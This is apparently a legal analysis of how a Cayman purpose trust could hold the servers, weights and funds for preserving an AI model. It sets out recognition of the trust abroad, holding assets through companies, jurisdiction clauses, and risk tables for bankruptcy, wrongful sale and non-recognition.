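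In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo-app company Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models it had built from users' photographs. A similar order against the AI developer would cover the copies the developer controls. The trust's copies should survive if the trust company is independent of the developer. If the developer could still tell the trust company what to do, a court could require the developer to have those copies deleted too, much as the Nevada court required the Andersons to bring back their money.

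A Cayman court would probably not enforce the German order, because common-law courts traditionally refuse to enforce another country's penal, tax and other public law. That protects the cash in Cayman from a German fine, but the servers and the people operating them are in Germany. The trust company should obey the order there, since a trustee has no duty to commit a crime to carry out the trust's purpose.

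The trust company could then try to run the model in another country, if export rules allow the weights to leave. The United States adopted a licensing rule for exporting some model weights in January 2025 and announced in May that it would rescind the rule, so a trustee cannot assume that today's rules will last. If no country will allow the model to run, the trust company can still store the weights, which costs very little.

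A long ban could leave the trust with US$70 million in cash and investments and almost nothing to spend it on. The new owners would argue that the purpose had failed and that the money should return to the developer. The trust company would answer that half of the purpose, preserving the weights, is still possible. If the regulator also ordered deletion and the trust had no lawful copy anywhere, that argument would fail, and the trust company would have to ask the Cayman court to reform the trust unless the deed already provided for this.

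## Arranging an AI trust and testing it asset by asset

A developer cannot make a German or Saudi judge recognise a purpose trust, but it can reduce how often a judge has to decide whether to recognise one. In the example, the Cayman trust company owns the German servers and the Saudi shares in its own name, so a court hearing a dispute about either soon has to decide what a trustee is. A company, a rental contract or a bank account in a country with trusts can keep that question from reaching the foreign court. These arrangements cost money, and a careless developer can undo any of them.

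### Holding foreign assets through a company

The trustee forms a Cayman company, takes all its shares, and transfers the German servers and the Saudi shares to it. The Cayman company then owns the servers and the Saudi shares, and the trustee owns only the shares in the Cayman company.

Suppose the developer's new owners sue for the servers in Frankfurt. The judge finds that an ordinary foreign company owns them. The company's title is the same whether its shareholder acts for itself, for a family or for an AI model. The judge can therefore decide the case without ruling on whether Germany recognises the trust.

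The new owners could claim the shares in the Cayman company instead. Under the rule in the UK Supreme Court's *Akers and others v Samba Financial Group* (2017), those shares would be located in Cayman, whose law allows the trust.

The enforcer would have less direct control than before. The company's directors owe their duties to the company, so the enforcer cannot normally sue them for neglecting the model. But the trustee can dismiss the directors, and the enforcer can sue the trustee for failing to use that power. *Luxe Holding v Midland Resources*, a 2010 English case that the UK Supreme Court approved in *Akers*, supports this approach. Midland had agreed to sell shares in 20 companies, most of them Russian or Ukrainian, which it held through subsidiaries. Mr Justice Roth did not consider the subsidiaries an obstacle, because a court could order Midland to have them transfer the shares.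 A Cayman court could similarly order the trustee to make the company keep the model running.

Section 109 of Cayman's purpose-trust statute allows companies to be used in this way. Land in Cayman cannot be part of a STAR trust, but the trust may own an interest in a company that holds such land. According to Mourant, finance lawyers also often use STAR trusts to hold the shares of "orphan" companies, which are formed for a single deal and belong to none of the parties to it. A Cayman trust company would therefore find the arrangement familiar.

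The British Virgin Islands' VISTA trust is designed to hold company shares. According to Harneys' *Comparison of key trust features*, it frees the trustee from responsibility for managing the company. That suits a founder who wants the trustee to stay out of the family business. It would be a poor choice for an AI trust, because the directors would have little supervision and the model could not complain about them.

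A company also has creditors, who must be paid before its shareholder. If it has US$30 million of servers and owes US$4 million for electricity, the trust's stake is worth about US$26 million. But someone injured by the model would normally sue the company that ran it and could not reach the Swiss account. A court might be less willing to respect that separation if the trustee had deliberately left the company without money or insurance.

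Local law still applies to whatever the company owns. A German regulator can switch off servers whether the company or the trustee owns them. Tax law may also look through a foreign company to the assets it holds. For example, Gowling WLG's *Owning French real estate in trust* explains that French tax law treats shares in a foreign company as French assets if the company mainly owns French land.

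The Cayman company does not avoid Saudi limits on foreign ownership, since it is as foreign as the trustee. Al-Eqtisadiah, a Saudi business newspaper, reported in August 2026 that foreigners could still own no more than 49% of a Saudi company. If the data-centre company is subject to that limit and foreign investors already hold almost 49% of it, the Cayman company may be unable to buy more shares or even to register a transfer.

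A company also does not help if the settlor keeps control. Mondaq's *An offshore perspective on the true effect of Mr Pugachev's trusts* describes how Sergei Pugachev added some property to his New Zealand trusts through underlying companies. The English court still made that property available to his creditors. An AI developer should not put its own engineers on the company's board.

### Where people run the company

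Germany traditionally applies the company law of the place where a company is actually managed, its "real seat", rather than the place where it is registered. If the directors of the Cayman company meet and make their decisions in Cayman, both places are the same. If they run it from San Francisco, it probably still counts as a Cayman company in Germany. Germany follows the rule of the country where the company is managed if that rule points to the place of incorporation (Mondaq's *Foreign corporations in Germany*), and American courts generally use such a rule.

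The danger is a foreign company managed from Germany. The Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Company Law (International)* (2012) explains that such a company traditionally lost its legal capacity, but German courts later softened this rule by treating the company as a partnership. In 2008, for example, Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated a Swiss company managed in Germany as a partnership with legal capacity.

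ADVANT Beiten's *Brexit and its effects on dispute resolution* explains that, since Brexit, German law treats a British company managed from Germany as a partnership or a sole trader, and its shareholders may be directly liable for its debts. A company with a single shareholder cannot be a partnership, because a partnership needs at least two partners.

The plan for the AI trust could fail if a German judge treated the Cayman company as a sole trader. The trust company is the only shareholder, so the judge would conclude that the trust company owned the servers directly. The judge would then have to consider the trust after all, and the trust company might also owe the electricity bill.

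The question can also come up when nobody disputes the trust. PwC's *Does a letterbox company have legal capacity?* describes a case in which Germany's highest tax court suspended a property-tax bill because it was unclear whether an offshore company in the transaction had legal capacity. The Cayman company therefore needs real directors who decide in Cayman what to buy, whom to hire and when to move the model. A contractor in Frankfurt can replace broken parts but should not make those decisions.

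A company from another European Union country would be safer in Germany. Rödl & Partner (2024) describe a company that was formed outside the EU and later converted into a Luxembourg company. The appeal court in Karlsruhe held that Germany must recognise it because Luxembourg did, regardless of where it was formed. If the trustee held the servers through a Luxembourg company, the trust's shares would be in Luxembourg, which has joined the Convention and would normally have to recognise the trust. The trustee would pay for a second set of accounts and tax advice, but this may be worthwhile for US$30 million of servers.

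A German company would be a worse choice. German judges would understand it, but its shares would be in Germany, so the trustee would need Germany to recognise the trust's ownership of the shares instead of its ownership of the servers. According to an EU report on EU Monitor, a German *Treuhand* can hold company shares in a way that resembles a trust, but using one would again give the developer's new owners a way to get the assets back.

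### Moving the money and renting the machines

Mourant recommends keeping a Cayman trust's assets in Cayman as far as possible, so that a foreign court order cannot attach directly to them. If the trustee moved the Swiss account there, US$55 million of the US$100 million would be under the law that governs the trust. But more than half the fund would depend on one small jurisdiction and perhaps one bank. Switzerland already has to recognise the trust, so moving the account would help less than moving the servers out of the trustee's name.

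Jersey might be a sensible place to hold part of the money. The trustee should choose the location early, whether or not it is Jersey, because a hurried transfer after a claim would look much like Zhang Lan's attempt to empty her company's account.

Renting computing power reduces the trust's exposure abroad more than the company method does, because the trust then owns no machines there. Suppose that suitable servers cost US$500,000 a month to rent and the trustee pays one month in advance. At any time, the trust has only that payment at risk with the provider, instead of US$30 million of hardware. The provider treats the Cayman trust company as a customer and has no reason to ask whether German law recognises trusts.

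This arrangement makes the trust dependent on the provider, which may raise its charges, go bankrupt or refuse to run a controversial model. At US$6 million a year, the US$30 million the developer would have spent on servers lasts only five years, though servers wear out too. The trustee should keep its own encrypted copies of the weights and test whether the model runs with a second provider.

Leasing particular machines is an intermediate option. In *Bristol Airport v Powdrill*, a case discussed in *Akers*, an English judge thought that a company leasing an aircraft had a property right in it. Each aircraft has unique features, so a court would order the owner to honour the lease rather than pay damages. Racks of identical processors are easier to replace, so the trustee of an AI trust should not rely on winning the same argument.

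### Moving the trust to another country

A deed can let the trustee change the governing law, or hand the trust over to a trustee in another country, whose law then applies. This would be useful if, for example, Cayman repealed its purpose-trust statute. Under section 108 of the Cayman Islands statute, the new law must recognise a STAR trust as valid, leave its objects materially unaffected and let the enforcer enforce them. Japanese law would probably fail this test because of its 20-year limit.

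The Privy Council's *Crociani and others v Crociani and others* (2014) shows that moving a trust after a dispute has begun can go badly. The trust began under Bahamian law and moved to Jersey law when trustees there took over in 2007. In late 2011 a daughter of the settlor accused the Jersey trustees of wrongdoing. In February 2012 they resigned and appointed a company in Mauritius to replace them. The daughter sued in Jersey anyway and asked the court to reverse the appointment as an abuse of the trustees' powers.

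Collas Crill's *Trusts on tour* calls a trust "mobile" if its governing law and its courts are meant to move together. The firm finds few reported cases on such trusts and describes the clauses drafters have tried as awkward. The AI trust's deed should instead list the countries the trust may move to and require the enforcer's consent to any move. The developer should have no say. Cayman law would let it keep the power to change the governing law, but if the developer were sold, its new owners would control that power.

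A clause that automatically moves the trust as soon as a court threatens it is unwise. A judge may see it as an attempt to escape judgments, as the English court saw Pugachev's clause. It also doesn't protect the servers, which stay in Germany when the trust moves to Jersey.

### Naming the court

The clause in *Crociani* only named a country as "the forum for the administration of the trusts", so it did not choose a court. The Privy Council thought a drafter who meant a court would probably have used the word "courts".

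Singapore's Court of Appeal read a similar clause differently in *Ivanishvili v Credit Suisse Trust* (2020). According to Soh's *Trusts and jurisdiction clauses* (2020), the judges accepted that the clause concerned jurisdiction but did not think it made one country's courts the only place to sue. The jurisdiction clause in the AI trust's deed should therefore say "the courts of the Cayman Islands" and "exclusive", and list the people and disputes it covers. It should also make an exception for emergencies, so that if someone is about to remove the servers, the trustee can ask a German court for help the same day.

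A foreign court may not honour even a well-written clause, and delay weakens the trustee's position. By the time the Cayman court heard the guardian's application in *Stingray*, the Milan case was ready for a final hearing (Carey Olsen, 2021).

### Naming a second trustee and a final recipient

The deed can name a Jersey trust company to take over if the Cayman trustee becomes insolvent, acts dishonestly or refuses to act. This costs a modest standby fee and makes it more likely that an honest trustee can sue in Switzerland.

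Under section 105 of the Cayman Islands statute, knowingly running a STAR trust without the required Cayman trust corporation is an offence punishable by up to five years in prison. The requirement ends if the trust moves to another governing law, so the deed should either move the trust to Jersey law when the Jersey company is appointed or appoint that company alongside a new Cayman trustee.

The company method makes the handover easier because the new trustee needs only the shares in the Cayman company, rather than separate transfers under German and Saudi law. A Cayman court also has direct power over that company's share register.

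The purpose may also fail, for example if every government bans the model. If the Cayman court cannot reform the trust consistently with its general intent, section 104 requires the trustee to deal with the property as though the trust had failed. The developer would then have the best claim to the property, unless the deed names someone else.

An AI safety charity is a reasonable choice, but it would gain if the model ceased to exist, like the person entitled to the leftover money in the case about the mare. The charity should therefore neither be the enforcer nor choose the enforcer. The deed should also limit what triggers the gift, so that if a German court refuses to recognise the trust, the charity does not receive the US$55 million in Switzerland and Cayman, where the trust still works.

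A clause in the deed may not be enough, because a court that refuses to recognise the trust may also ignore its terms. The developer can guard against this by signing a separate contract that assigns to the charity, in advance, any right the developer might have to get the assets back. The developer's new owners would then have to give the charity whatever they recovered. The developer's creditors could challenge the assignment if it was itself a gift they were entitled to undo.

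### Four tests of the US$100 million trust

The figures below illustrate how the rules work and are not forecasts. They follow from these assumptions:

- The assets keep their original values, and the trustee has spent nothing.
- The developer owned everything it gave and completed each transfer on 1 January 2027.
- It was solvent and honest at the time, and kept no control over the trust.
- The trust company is solvent and directly owns all four assets.
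- In the third test, the trustee sells only one asset, and a dishonest officer spends the price.

"Safe" means the trust probably keeps the asset. "In doubt" means a court could reasonably decide either way, and "lost" means the trust cannot get the asset back.

| Event | Asset | Result | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sues | All four, US$100 million | Safe | No court has to decide whether the trust exists |
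| The developer goes bankrupt after three years | Swiss account, US$40 million | Safe | American law does not undo an honest gift of this age by a solvent company |
| The developer goes bankrupt after three years | German servers, US$30 million | In doubt | German insolvency law can reverse even an honest gift for four years |
| The developer goes bankrupt after three years | Saudi shares, US$15 million | Safe | Same American rule as for the Swiss account |
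| The developer goes bankrupt after three years | Cayman cash, US$15 million | Safe | Cayman law requires an intent to defraud |
| The trustee wrongly sells to an innocent buyer | Swiss account, US$40 million | Lost if sold | The law governing the account usually protects a buyer who paid in good faith |
| The trustee wrongly sells to an innocent buyer | German servers, US$30 million | Lost if sold | German law gives the buyer good title |
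| The trustee wrongly sells to an innocent buyer | Saudi shares, US$15 million | Lost if sold | Registration in Saudi Arabia gives the buyer clean title |
| The trustee wrongly sells to an innocent buyer | Cayman cash, US$15 million | Lost if spent | Someone who gave value in good faith can keep the money |
| A German court refuses recognition | Swiss account, US$40 million | Safe | Switzerland applies the Convention |
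| A German court refuses recognition | German servers, US$30 million | In doubt | The court may treat either the trust company or the developer as owner |
| A German court refuses recognition | Saudi shares, US$15 million | Safe | The ruling does not change the Saudi share register |
| A German court refuses recognition | Cayman cash, US$15 million | Safe | The firewall bars judgments based on a lack of trusts in foreign law |

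In the bankruptcy test, US$70 million is safe and US$30 million is in doubt. To recover the servers, the American bankruptcy trustee would still have to persuade a German court to apply the German rule, probably by having separate insolvency proceedings opened there. If the developer filed for bankruptcy after 1 January 2031, the four-year period would have ended and the servers would be safe too.

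The developer's solvency matters far more than the German rule. If the gift left the developer with too little money to pay its debts, American state law would let the bankruptcy trustee challenge the whole transfer. The US$15 million in Cayman would be reasonably safe, because Cayman law requires an intent to defraud before a transfer can be set aside, but the other US$85 million would be in doubt.

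The trust is certain to lose something only in the wrongful sale test, where the loss ranges from US$15 million to US$40 million. This loss does not depend on recognition, because even English law protects an innocent buyer. Sweny, Brown and Croft, of the law firm Latham & Watkins, point out that other countries may protect more kinds of recipient.

The result is better if the money from the sale still exists. In *Luxe*, the buyer accepted that it had lost the Russian and Ukrainian shares when Midland sold them to someone else, and claimed the proceeds instead. Mr Justice Roth saw no reason a court could not make Midland hold that money for the buyer. If the AI trust's trustee sold the servers for US$30 million and left the money in its own bank account, the enforcer could probably recover all of it.

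The enforcer might also use section 64A of the Cayman Islands statute, which lets a court set aside a trustee's decision if the trustee overlooked something important and would otherwise have acted differently. The section presumably covers purpose trusts, because it expressly lets their enforcers apply, although it defines the powers it covers as ones that affect somebody's interests, which fits poorly with a trust that has no beneficiaries. The section protects innocent buyers, so it would not help against one. It is better to prevent the sale, for instance by requiring the enforcer's signature for any transaction above US$1 million.

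A German court that refuses to recognise the trust could treat the trust company as full owner, in which case the model keeps running, or as the developer's agent, in which case the new owners get the servers. If those servers held the trust's only copy of the model, the loss would be much worse than losing US$30 million. A backup drive in Cayman costs very little, though guarding it properly costs more.

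The table assumes that the German court rules only on the servers. If the court also ordered the trust company to repay the rest of the gift, the new owners could try to enforce that judgment in Zurich against the US$40 million in the Swiss account, because Switzerland and the EU enforce many of each other's judgments under the Lugano Convention. German courts can sometimes hear a case against a foreign defendant because it has property in Germany, so owning the servers directly makes such a lawsuit easier to bring.

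### The same tests with a Cayman company

Now suppose the trustee transferred the servers and the Saudi shares to a Cayman company soon after receiving them. The directors run the company from Cayman, and it has no debts. The other assumptions stay the same. The trustee now owns the Swiss account, the Cayman cash and US$45 million of shares in the Cayman company.

| Event | Trustee owns everything directly | Servers and Saudi shares in a company | Change |
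|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sues | US$100 million safe | US$100 million safe | None |
| The developer goes bankrupt after three years | US$70 million safe, US$30 million in doubt | US$70 million safe, US$30 million in doubt | None |
| The trustee wrongly sells to an innocent buyer | At most US$40 million lost | At most US$45 million lost | US$5 million worse |
| A German court refuses recognition | US$70 million safe, US$30 million in doubt | US$100 million safe | US$30 million moves from doubt to safety |

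The company makes no difference in the bankruptcy test because the creditors object to the developer's gift, whoever holds the servers now. That could change if the developer instead gave US$30 million in cash and the company used it to buy servers from a manufacturer at full price. The developer would never have given away any German machines, so the German rule on gifts would have much less to apply to, and the US$30 million would probably be safe in this test too.

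A wrongful sale becomes slightly more dangerous because a dishonest trustee can now sell the servers and the Saudi shares together by selling the company. Cayman law also protects an innocent buyer of the company's shares. Separate companies for the servers and the Saudi shares would bring the largest possible loss back to US$40 million and prevent someone with a claim over the servers from reaching the Saudi investment.

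The Cayman company does help against a dishonest buyer, but only if the buyer bought the company's own shares. If that buyer knew about the breach, the enforcer could recover the shares under Cayman law. If the company's directors instead sold the Saudi shares, Saudi law would still protect the buyer, as it protected Samba.

The US$30 million gain in the fourth test depends on where the company's real managers are. If they are in Frankfurt, a German judge may treat the company as a sole trader and the trust company as the true owner of the servers. The US$30 million would then be in doubt again, and the trust would have paid for the company without benefiting from it.

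None of the four tests shows a gain for the Saudi shares, because none involves the trust company's own debts. If the trust company went bankrupt while owning everything directly, its creditors might be able to seize the German servers and the Saudi shares, together worth US$45 million. If the Cayman company owned these assets instead, the creditors would first have to take that company's shares, which Cayman law keeps out of the trust company's estate. This would move all US$45 million from doubtful to safe, 1.5 times as much as in the German test.
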